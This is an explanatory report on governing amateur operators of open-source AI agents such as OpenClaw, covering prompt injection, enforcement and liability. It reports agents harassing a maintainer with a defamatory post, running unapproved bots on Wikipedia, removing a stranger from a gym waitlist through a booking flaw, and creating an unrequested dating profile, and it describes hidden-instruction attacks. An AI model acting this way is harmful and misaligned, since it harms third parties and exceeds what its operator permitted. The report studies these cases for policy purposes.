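# Governing Millions of Amateur Operators of Open-Source AI Agents

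## Open-source agents and the people who run them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as opening files, sending messages, filling in web forms and running commands. Some companies run agents as a service, and they can monitor the agents, change them quickly or close a customer's account. But anyone can download an open-source agent, alter it and run it on a laptop or a rented server without opening an account with its developers. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025.

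The operator of an open-source AI agent is the person who installs it, gives it accounts and instructions, and can switch it off. Many operators are amateurs, meaning they act outside any job or organisation and lack the skill to secure the software or check what it does. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed or tried several ways to limit the damage agents do, including liability, official warnings, safer settings, registration and insurance. Almost all of these require someone who can see what an agent is doing or stop it, and who can do so depends on how the software works.

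### How OpenClaw carries out a task

OpenClaw is an agent framework, software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging so that the model can act rather than only take in and return text. In a modest example from OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, an agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity is coming up. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how agents of this kind execute a request, and the school example follows the same path.

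The parent types the request into Telegram, a messaging app. It arrives at the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the parent's computer. The gateway keeps the connections to the messaging apps open and checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The framework then assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the parent's message, the recent conversation, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and passages from the agent's memory.

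That memory consists largely of plain text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an early 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the original set. One file holds facts about the operator, and another, SOUL.md, holds rules for the agent's behaviour. Both the operator and the agent can edit these files. Pirch and colleagues point out that rules in such files only steer the model. Nothing enforces them, and text that enters the prompt later can override them.

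The framework then sends the prompt to the language model. This usually means sending it over the internet to a model provider, a company that sells access to its model, but some operators download an open-weight model and run it at home. The model returns either an answer or a call to a tool, which is a program with fixed inputs. Here, it might call the email tool to get unread messages from the school's address. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a limit. The last message then goes back through the gateway to Telegram.

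A skill is a downloadable package that gives an agent instructions for a task. Pirch and colleagues explain that these instructions mostly describe how to reach a goal, and that the model selects which tools to call at run time. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different days, although people often take it for a fixed script. Some skills also include their own programs.

The agent described so far acts only when somebody writes to it, but to watch an inbox it must also run on a schedule. Early versions of OpenClaw ran the agent at intervals to read a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced that file, and first setup creates one job, a "Proactive check", that normally runs every 30 minutes. The agent therefore reads the parent's mail even at three in the morning. In the standard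 set-up for a single operator, it also runs commands without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as intentional.

Long-running agents can also lose important information, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and the framework periodically condenses the conversation to fit. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes an OpenClaw user, Summer Yue, whose agent lost her original instruction this way.

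### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent will follow them. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives an everyday example in which an operator asks the agent to research a topic and write a social media post about it. A web page in the search results has instructions hidden in its code. After reading them, the agent may run harmful commands or put the operator's secrets into the post. The parent's agent is vulnerable in the same way, since an email that looks like a notice about a school trip could contain, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

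The attack works because the model receives the operator's request and the stranger's text as one continuous text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular frameworks and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted material this way. They do not expect models to become reliably resistant in the foreseeable future, and they recommend designing the surrounding software as if an attacker already controlled the model.

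OpenClaw's maintainers take much the same view. In their documentation, they tell operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. They also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the report shows something more, such as a way around a login or a sandbox (an area that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer). This is coherent as engineering, but it leaves the job of limiting what a manipulated agent can reach to the operator, who may never have heard of prompt injection.

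### Who can see and stop an agent

Several parties have a hand in the parent's school alert, and each has a different view of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Framework maintainers | The code, bug reports, a rough count of installations | Nothing on a running copy; they can publish a repaired version |
| Model provider | The prompts and replies, and the account that pays for them | Single requests or the whole account; nothing if the operator runs an open-weight model at home |
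| Hosting company | The customer's account, payments and network traffic | The rented server; it has no role when the agent runs on a home computer |
| Skill marketplace | The skills that people upload and download | New downloads of a skill, though not copies already on people's machines |
| Site or app where the agent acts | The agent's posts, messages and purchases on that site | The agent's account there |
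| Operator | Files, logs and conversations, if the operator looks | Everything: the operator can withdraw the passwords or switch the agent off |

OpenClaw's maintainers have less control over installed copies than people used to phone apps tend to expect. According to a VentureBeat interview reposted by Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to update all copies at once, so each operator has to install each repair. The maintainers also do not know who the operators are. OpenClaw's telemetry page describes an installation count that stores no identifiers and that any operator can turn off.

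The model provider perhaps has the best view outside the operator's home, since most of what the agent reads and decides passes through the provider's servers as text. The school-email site receives only a login and some searches, which might not look like an agent's activity. Only the operator can combine this information, but the half-hourly check runs even when the operator is asleep.

### From Warelay to version 2.0

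Steinberger first released the project as Warelay on November 24, 2025. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, and late that month a post on the technology forum Hacker News brought it a mass audience. It became Moltbot on January 27, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, whose model is named Claude, and OpenClaw on January 30. In the same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for agents. Hobbyists bought up Mac Mini computers to run their agents day and night, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

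In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, one of the largest model providers. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that keeping OpenClaw open source had always been important to him. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project with a small paid staff. OpenAI is one of its major donors, and the foundation says Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI. The maintainers and one model provider are therefore less separate than the table suggests. Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026, with contributions from 933 developers.

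Pirch and colleagues sort OpenClaw and similar agents by design into general-purpose frameworks like OpenClaw, security-focused versions (IronClaw), versions with small codebases (Nanobot), and wrappers that run an existing agent inside a protected environment (Nvidia's NemoClaw). Other agents include ArkClaw, KimiClaw, QClaw and Nous Research's Hermes Agent, which also has scheduled wake-ups. Microsoft's Scout, which is for business customers, uses OpenClaw's code. Meta's Muse, a hosted consumer agent modelled on OpenClaw, launched in September 2026.

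Copies of OpenClaw matter as much for governance as the original. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone republish the code with changes, and its page on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, showed 73,120 forks (public copies made for modification) on April 17, 2026. Most forks of any project are inactive, but if a government made the foundation add a restriction, anyone could publish a version without it. When one route closes, operators may switch to another instead of stopping. This is called displacement, and it could undermine most measures aimed at a single company.

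### How many operators there are

Writers commonly describe OpenClaw's use in millions. UN University places it on "millions of ordinary machines", and *Agents Unleashed* reported millions of installations within a few days of the January surge. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), a paper on institutions for agent societies, gives a figure of more than 2 million monthly active users. The foundation's mid-2026 announcement said 4.5 million new "claws" were being created every week. Other published figures measure interest in the project. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put its GitHub stars, or bookmarks, at more than 370,000 by August, and a Reuters report on Channel Africa repeated Steinberger's early figure of 2 million website visitors in a week.

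| Published figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 370,000 stars | Ma and colleagues | GitHub accounts that bookmarked the project |
| 2 million visitors in one week | Channel Africa | People or programs that opened a web page |
| Almost 500,000 instances | Claw Times | Running copies that answer from the public internet |
| Over 770,000 agents, about 90,700 of them active | Ruan | Accounts on Moltbook |
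| Over 2 million monthly active users | Ruan | Unclear |
| 4.5 million new claws a week | OpenClaw Foundation | Unclear, probably new installations |

None of these figures is a count of people. Someone can star a project without installing it, and many operators presumably never star anything. One person can register dozens of agents on Moltbook. A security executive found the half-million instances in a live search during the VentureBeat interview, which left out every copy that can't be reached from the internet. That number had doubled in a week, which may be due as much to the search as to growth. Ruan cites another scan that found about 135,000 instances.

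The two largest figures are the hardest to believe as headcounts. Companies can report monthly active users because their users log in, but self-hosted software, which runs on the operator's own computer or rented server, has no central login. Ruan's 2 million also equals the number of website visitors in that single week of early 2026, and may be the same figure relabeled. If each of the foundation's 4.5 million claws a week represented a new operator, the number of operators would pass Ruan's total in just over three days and 230 million in a year. Most of these claws must be repeat installations, automated tests, additional agents run by the same person, or experiments that were soon abandoned.

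Download counts don't show how many people run OpenClaw either. Many users get it through npm, a public registry of software packages. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every file it serves, including those sent to build servers, mirrors and robots. OpenClaw also published 106 releases in its first 230 days, so an operator who installed each one would be counted as 106 downloads.

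A sceptic on Hacker News, in *OpenClaw stats don't add up*, noticed that the most popular skill had only 35,000 installs when the project had 247,000 stars. The gap is suggestive but weak evidence, because OpenClaw comes with dozens of skills and an operator may never need the marketplace. The project's own installation count is newer and probably the best measure available, though the project describes it as counting installations that report in, "not people or engagement". By contrast, ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) could give a first-week user count because Meta runs the service.

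There seems to be good evidence that hundreds of thousands of copies are running. People have probably installed the agents millions of times in total. Millions of people may have an agent running today, but nobody has shown this. Even the low figures rule out inspecting operators one by one, but the cost of a register or the price of an insurance pool would depend heavily on which figure is right.

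### What operators are able to do

In early 2026, an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" to run safely without knowing how to use a command line (controlling a computer by typing instructions). The security company Trend Micro also judged OpenClaw unsuitable for casual use, because operators can grant it any permission without an enforced security check.

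People without those skills installed it anyway. The foundation counts millions who are "experiencing high agency software building for the first time", and adds that many had never written a line of code. The caution above applies to its numbers, but there is little reason to doubt the description. The hurdle Shadow had in mind has also been getting lower. InfoQ (2026) reports that version 2.0 detects the ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions already on a computer and moves much of the configuration into conversations with the agent after it starts running. For a while the awkward installation had worked as a crude test of competence, but a beginner can now have a working agent before learning what the settings do.

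*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three successive barriers for such beginners. The first is not knowing that a risk exists, because the warnings are in specialist language. The second is being unable to find out what to do about it, and the third is lacking the basic computer skills to carry out the remedy. The barriers come from reasoning and earlier research on security software, so the paper provides no basis for estimating how many operators are stuck at each one. The order is still useful because it shows that a clear warning gets an operator past only the first barrier.

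Ma and colleagues collected Reddit posts from January 31 to April 26, 2026, kept those that described the writer's own experience with OpenClaw, and used a language model to label what the writer cared about and whether the agent had met that need. Of the 73,093 posts they analysed, most of those about what the agent delivered were favourable, but most of those about supervising it were not. Among posts that mentioned a consequence, 67.7% of those about getting the task done described a need as met, compared with 34.7% of those about the burden of cost and effort and 10.7% of those about exposure to risk.

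The last figure probably overstates the problem, because people who write about a risk are usually complaining about it. But Reddit users who discuss agent software are likely to be more technical than the average operator, which biases the figure in the opposite direction. If even they struggle to track what an agent costs, what it can access and when it has to ask for permission, amateurs are unlikely to do better.

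### Harm to the operator and harm to others

An agent can harm its operator by running up a bill, deleting work or exposing passwords, and early users reported cost overruns and leaked credentials. It can also harm people who never chose to deal with an agent. Willison recounts that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

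The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm justify different amounts of interference. Adults may generally take risks with their own money and files, and an operator who is harmed by their own mistake has a reason to learn from it. On that view, a government should go little further than providing information and sensible default settings. Zheng and colleagues' first barrier weakens this argument somewhat, since a person who does not know of a risk has not really accepted it. The argument does not apply to harm to others. Shambaugh did not accept the risk and could not have protected himself, and the agent's operator suffers no consequences unless some rule imposes them.

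Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and told it to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible partners. Luo had not asked it to do this, and he said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

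Luo had given the agent a vague goal and broad access, so signing up for one more agent site was within what he had permitted, though well outside what he had intended. Nobody had attacked the agent, and no component had failed. Luo was not an amateur in any obvious sense, so a test of technical skill would not have prevented it. The immediate harm was to Luo, who was misrepresented in public, but other people on the site were also being sorted as matches for a man who did not know he was on it. The news agency AFP looked through prominent MoltMatch profiles and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model who had installed no software and had not given her consent.

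An operator's carelessness can also harm other people. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on a distinction between threats to the agent and threats through the agent. An attacker who takes over a badly secured agent can use the operator's accounts to send messages to people who trust the operator. Even without an attack, a parent who dismisses the risk of a leak puts other families at risk too, because the parent's inbox contains their addresses and the school's notes about their children.

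## What it takes to enforce a rule against anonymous operators

Making an operator answer for harm to a stranger takes four steps. Somebody has to notice that an agent has broken the rule, then attribute the breach to the person who operates the agent. A court, police force or company then has to reach that person, and its chances depend on where the person lives and what the pursuit costs. Finally, it has to impose a consequence the person cares about, such as a payment, a conviction or the loss of an account.

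A rule is enforceable to the extent that all four steps are likely to succeed, because a failure at any one of them is enough to protect the operator. For example, a victim who finds the operator, sues and wins still gets nothing if the operator is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages.

### The expected sanction

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker's offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment:

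expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to comparing the gain with p × f, the expected sanction. Splitting Becker's single probability into the first three steps gives:

expected sanction = P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(reach) × penalty

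Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody notices half of all breaches, that investigators can attribute a tenth of those, that a court can reach three in ten of the people they name, and that the penalty is $10,000:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $150

The operator has a 1.5% chance of paying, so a $10,000 penalty deters about as much as a certain fine of $150. The penalty would have to be about $67,000 to outweigh a gain of $1,000. Becker noted that raising fines costs a state less than catching more people, but this works only up to what offenders own, and many amateurs don't have $67,000. Raising the chance of attribution from 10% to 80% would increase the expected penalty to $1,200 while leaving the fine at $10,000.

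The formula probably overstates how well sanctions deter amateurs. Becker assumed that an offender decides to commit an offence, but a careless operator only decides not to watch their agent. If one unwatched agent in a hundred harms somebody in a given year (another invented figure), the expected sanction for not watching is $1.50 a year, less than the value of the few minutes it would take to read the agent's logs. Few people do such sums anyway. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have generally found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, which is another reason to work on the probabilities first.

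### Anonymous, pseudonymous and unidentified operators

An anonymous operator has left no usable record that connects them to the agent. A pseudonymous operator uses a lasting invented name, and a company may know their real name. An unidentified operator has hidden nothing, but nobody has asked who they are yet. All three look the same to a victim, who sees an unfamiliar account name. A message may be enough to find an unidentified operator, but finding a pseudonymous one may take a court order, and an anonymous one may stay hidden however much the victim spends.

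Staying anonymous is hard because the operator has to avoid paying with a card in their own name and conceal their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) every time they log in. Most amateurs lack the skill to do this, so many are probably easier to trace than they think.

| Party | Record that may identify the operator | How a victim or the police could get it |
|---|---|---|
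| Framework maintainers | Usually none, unless the operator has reported a bug or contributed code | From the project's public pages |
| Model provider | Payment card, account email, IP addresses, and the prompts themselves | Court order or subpoena for account details; police usually need a warrant for prompts |
| Hosting company | Payment card, billing address, IP addresses used to log in | Court order or subpoena, once someone knows which company it is |
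| Skill marketplace | The account that uploaded a skill; often nothing about people who downloaded it | Court order or subpoena |
| Site or app where the agent acts | Account email, the IP address of the agent's machine, sometimes a phone number | Court order or subpoena; the usual starting point, since the victim knows the site |
| Email provider | Recovery address or phone number, IP addresses | Court order or subpoena |
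| Internet access provider | The customer who was using a given IP address at a given time | A further order, before the provider deletes its logs |

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed person as "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena ordering a company to hand over its records. English courts can issue a similar order, named after the 1974 Norwich Pharmacal case, against a company that got mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing. American police can demand basic customer details with a subpoena under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, but they generally need a judge's warrant to read private messages. When the company is abroad, police often have to make a treaty request, which can take months.

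Identifying an operator usually requires more than one record. The site may supply an IP address that belongs to a hosting company, whose login records lead to a home connection. The internet provider can name the customer, but that customer may share the house with four other people. If each of four such steps succeeded 70% of the time, the whole trace would succeed only 24% of the time. A virtual private network (a service that hides the user's IP address), a prepaid card or an expired log can stop the trace at any step.

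### The MJ Rathbun case

On February 10, 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. According to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, benchmarks suggested it would make the code about 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Matplotlib's policy requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, this task was reserved as practice for beginners, even though describing it had taken longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

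Within eight hours, the agent had published a 1,100-word attack on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the matplotlib discussion. It had gone through Shambaugh's past code and searched the web for personal information about him. According to Shambaugh's original post, the agent attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

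Nobody claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked the public for help with forensics. Robert Lehmann showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, where the incident took place. The record Shambaugh put together shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 straight hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, since no human keeps such hours, but it doesn't rule out that a person sent the agent an instruction at some point.

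The operator then got in touch anonymously and called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer, closed off from the operator's own files) and had its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several providers, which meant no single company could see everything the agent did. It is unclear whether the operator intended this.

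The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and reported telling the agent afterwards only "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

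The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to champion free speech. Under "The Only Real Rule", the instructions are not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, but here a page of plain English was enough. The agent may have written some of the lines, and the operator didn't know when the instruction not to stand down had appeared.

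Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

| What happened | Odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The speed of the research and writing, the activity record, a prose style unlike the operator's, the later apology |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | Nobody can verify the statement, the operator could send messages throughout, and took six days to come forward |
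| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people posing as bots were common on Moltbook |

These are the judgements of Shambaugh, who was the target, though he set out the evidence on each side. The first two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but also noted how easily an operator could have ordered it. Logs of the operator's messages could have settled the question, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted both the virtual machine and the rented server.

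Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters little to future victims, because either way harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. It might matter more to a court deciding who was at fault. Before anyone had claimed the agent, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their ownership traceable, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these requirements.

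### Where enforcement stopped

The attack was easy to notice because the agent posted the link in front of Shambaugh, the person it had attacked. Enforcement stalled because he didn't know who the operator was, though several companies probably had records that could help identify them. GitHub had an account on file. Unreplug's *Judge the Code* mentions a Gmail address on the agent's profile, so Google may have had a phone number or login records. Somebody had presumably paid for the rented server. A court could have ordered these companies to disclose their records, but the operator came forward first, after Shambaugh had publicly invited them to do so, anonymously if they preferred.

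Security experts tell operators to isolate an agent and give it separate accounts, because this protects the operator's data. It also meant that MJ Rathbun had no access to its operator's real name or home address and so could not reveal them. Following the best safety advice therefore makes an operator harder to trace.

Switching between models made it harder for any one provider to notice a pattern in the agent's behaviour, but it may also have increased the number of companies able to name the operator, because every paid account is another record of the person who pays. Shambaugh could not have used those records without knowing which providers to ask, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as not identified.

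Nobody tested whether a court could reach the operator. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt. The sanction was voluntary. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the operator agreed. This achieved most of what the victim wanted, but it also destroyed the evidence. A rule that requires operators to shut down a harmful agent should probably require them to save its logs first.

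### Later cases

In March 2026, volunteer editors at Wikipedia noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was an AI agent. They blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, and the agent published several blog posts complaining about its treatment. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, but the editors did not need his name to block the account. A site can act against an account without identifying its operator or establishing jurisdiction over them. The penalty is light, though, since an operator can often open another account.

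In August, an Australian whom the press called only Andrew told the broadcaster ABC that he had asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. It found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the agent discovered the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person in first place.

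The gym could easily have traced the bookings to Andrew, because the agent was making them for him, but the problem would have been hard to notice. The person who lost the place might have blamed a glitch, and the story came out because Andrew told it. Using the illustrative probabilities above, the gym case would have a high chance of attribution and a very low chance of notice. The matplotlib case was the reverse, so a single reform is unlikely to fix both problems.

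The best comparison for what determined investigators can do is a hacking case that did not center on an AI agent. In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they believe to be members of TeamPCP, a group accused of hiding malicious code in hundreds of open-source programs. Private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs learned the 21-year-old's real name in June.

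A pseudonym can fail to hide even a skilled criminal, and amateurs leave more traces. But TeamPCP's alleged victims included more than 1,000 organisations, and the FBI helped with the case. No police force will put that much effort into a rude blog post or a lost place in a gym class. Attribution depends on how much somebody will spend on it, and most harm done by amateurs' agents will be too small to justify the expense.

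The Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock draws a different lesson by comparing agents with dogs and their wild relatives. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) classes what appears to be the matplotlib agent as a fox, an animal that does limited harm and has no owner. That seems factually wrong, because MJ Rathbun had an operator who sent it messages, paid its bills and eventually deleted it. Shambaugh just couldn't find that person. Truly ownerless agents might need a new legal status, which Weinstock considers, but the remedy for owners who are merely hard to find is better records.

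### Putting duties on gatekeepers

If punishing operators deters so few of them, the law can turn to the companies they depend on. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986), drawing on the law that governs accountants, lawyers and others whose help a dishonest company needs to sell its shares. A gatekeeper can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding its cooperation. Making it liable for failing to do so can work even when the wrongdoer can't be found or has nothing to lose, because refusing service prevents the harm without anyone having to catch the wrongdoer.

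Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who act like bouncers, deciding who gets in, from those who act like chaperones, staying to watch. A hosting company that checks a new customer's identity is a bouncer. A model provider could act as a chaperone because it receives the agent's prompts one after another.

Gatekeeper duties succeed, in Kraakman's account, only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
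2. The gatekeeper's own interests do not already lead it to prevent enough of the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The $150 example suggests that the first condition often holds for amateur operators, if the harm is serious enough to bother with. The second varies by organization. Wikipedia's editors protect the encyclopedia though no law requires it, whereas a model provider earns money from every prompt and has less reason to turn a customer away. Providers do look for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyberattacks by actors ranging from state services to lone individuals in a growing number of countries, but a provider has strong reasons of its own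 to stop cyberattacks.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. MJ Rathbun's operator was already using several providers and could easily have switched if one had refused service. An operator can also run an open-weight model at home without a provider. The site where an agent acts is harder to replace, because an agent trying to change matplotlib's code has to go to matplotlib's page on GitHub. The attack's web address shows that GitHub also hosted the agent's blog, so one company could have closed the account and taken down the post. The operator could still have published the same text elsewhere.

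Desai and Riedl (2026) make a related argument for relying on the services that agents connect to. Most online software has a client, which sends requests, and a server, which decides whether to carry them out. The server's owner can refuse an agent's request regardless of the agent's goal or who operates it. Desai and Riedl argue that this may constrain software more strongly than the law constrains a human agent. This protection fails when a server accepts a request it should refuse, as the gym's server did with the cancellation. A duty on the gym to check who is cancelling a booking would have protected its members from any agent or human trying to cancel someone else's booking. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because publishing a post is a normal use of a blog.

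The fourth condition is a particular problem for model providers. SOUL.md contained no forbidden instruction and no attempt to break the model's safeguards, and a request for a critical blog post looks much like any other writing task. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate complaints. A gatekeeper facing liability has a strong incentive to accept those errors, because it is liable for the harm it misses, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the customers it turns away.

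Participants in a workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, wanted to settle in advance which party is responsible for each stage, from configuring the model to deploying the agent. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* explains that each party could then price its risk and build suitable safeguards. That would help with Kraakman's second condition by giving a company a reason to act, but it wouldn't stop operators from going to a company outside the law's reach.

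### The value of anonymity

Making operators easier to trace carries a risk, because the records that expose a harasser can also expose a whistleblower, a dissident, or someone hiding from a violent former partner. Such people may have good reasons to use an agent, and the law often protects their anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because unpopular speakers may need protection from retaliation. Shambaugh's own restraint also supports caution, since strangers can punish a person named during a scandal in ways that no court would.

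South Korea tried the broad approach in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before they could post. The rule created a store of personal data worth stealing, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

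Tracing operators doesn't require making their names public. A company can keep a record of who an operator is and release it only when a court is satisfied that the victim has a real claim. The operator stays pseudonymous to the public but can still be found after serious harm. This seems the best compromise where courts are independent, but a poor one where the operator fears the government. The records could also be stolen. A company can reduce that risk by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, but this leaves less information for tracing operators.

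Sites may not need to identify operators to deal with lesser harms. Wikipedia blocked an agent without needing to know who ran it. A site could also limit how fast new accounts can act, or ask for a deposit that the operator loses if the agent breaks the rules. A deposit penalizes operators even if the site never learns their names, but it also keeps out people who can't afford it.

Another reply is that anonymity mainly protects speech, and many agents do things other than speak. They buy, book, cancel and send payments, often on sites that already ask customers who they are. Someone who wants an agent to move money has little reason to object to the bank knowing their name. This argument fits the gym case much better than the matplotlib case, where the harm came from a published opinion mixed with false statements of fact.

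American courts are deliberately cautious about unmasking anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking to identify an anonymous critic must first produce enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, a request to end the case before trial. Someone in Shambaugh's position would have to pay a lawyer to meet a similar test before learning whether the operator was a wealthy adult nearby or a teenager overseas.

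## Holding operators liable for what their agents do

A victim who has found the operator must still show a court why that person should pay. The victim can sue on several grounds, which differ mainly in what the victim must prove about the operator's state of mind or conduct. Most are torts, civil wrongs for which a court can award damages, and each American state and European country largely sets its own tort law.

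### What a claimant has to prove

Intent is the hardest to prove. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a person intends a harm if they act to cause it or know it is substantially certain to follow. So the claimant needs evidence of what the operator wanted or knew, such as a message telling the agent to attack someone.

An operator is reckless if they knew of a serious risk, or knew facts that made it obvious, and went ahead even though they could easily have avoided it. An earlier incident is often the best evidence of that knowledge. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, may have had no reason to expect this the first time. If he had then let the agent keep managing his bookings unchecked and it had done the same thing again, he could hardly have claimed that he didn't expect it.

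Negligence requires no guilty state of mind. The claimant must prove that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Inexperience does not lower the standard of care. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and it burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence. An amateur who has never heard of prompt injection would be held to the same standard.

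American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose that one unwatched agent in a hundred harms somebody in a given year and that the average harm is $10,000, which makes the expected harm $100. Reading the agent's logs for five minutes a day takes 30 hours a year, and almost anyone would value that time at more than $100. On these invented numbers, not reading the logs isn't negligent. Making the agent ask before it publishes anything might take an hour a year and prevent most of the harm, so skipping that step probably is. A claimant therefore does better to name a cheap precaution than to complain that nobody was watching.

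Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, only that the defendant's activity or property caused the harm and belongs to a category subject to strict liability. Standard examples are blasting and keeping wild animals, and California law adds dog bites. Personal AI agents fit the existing American categories badly. Under the Restatement, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and carries a high risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

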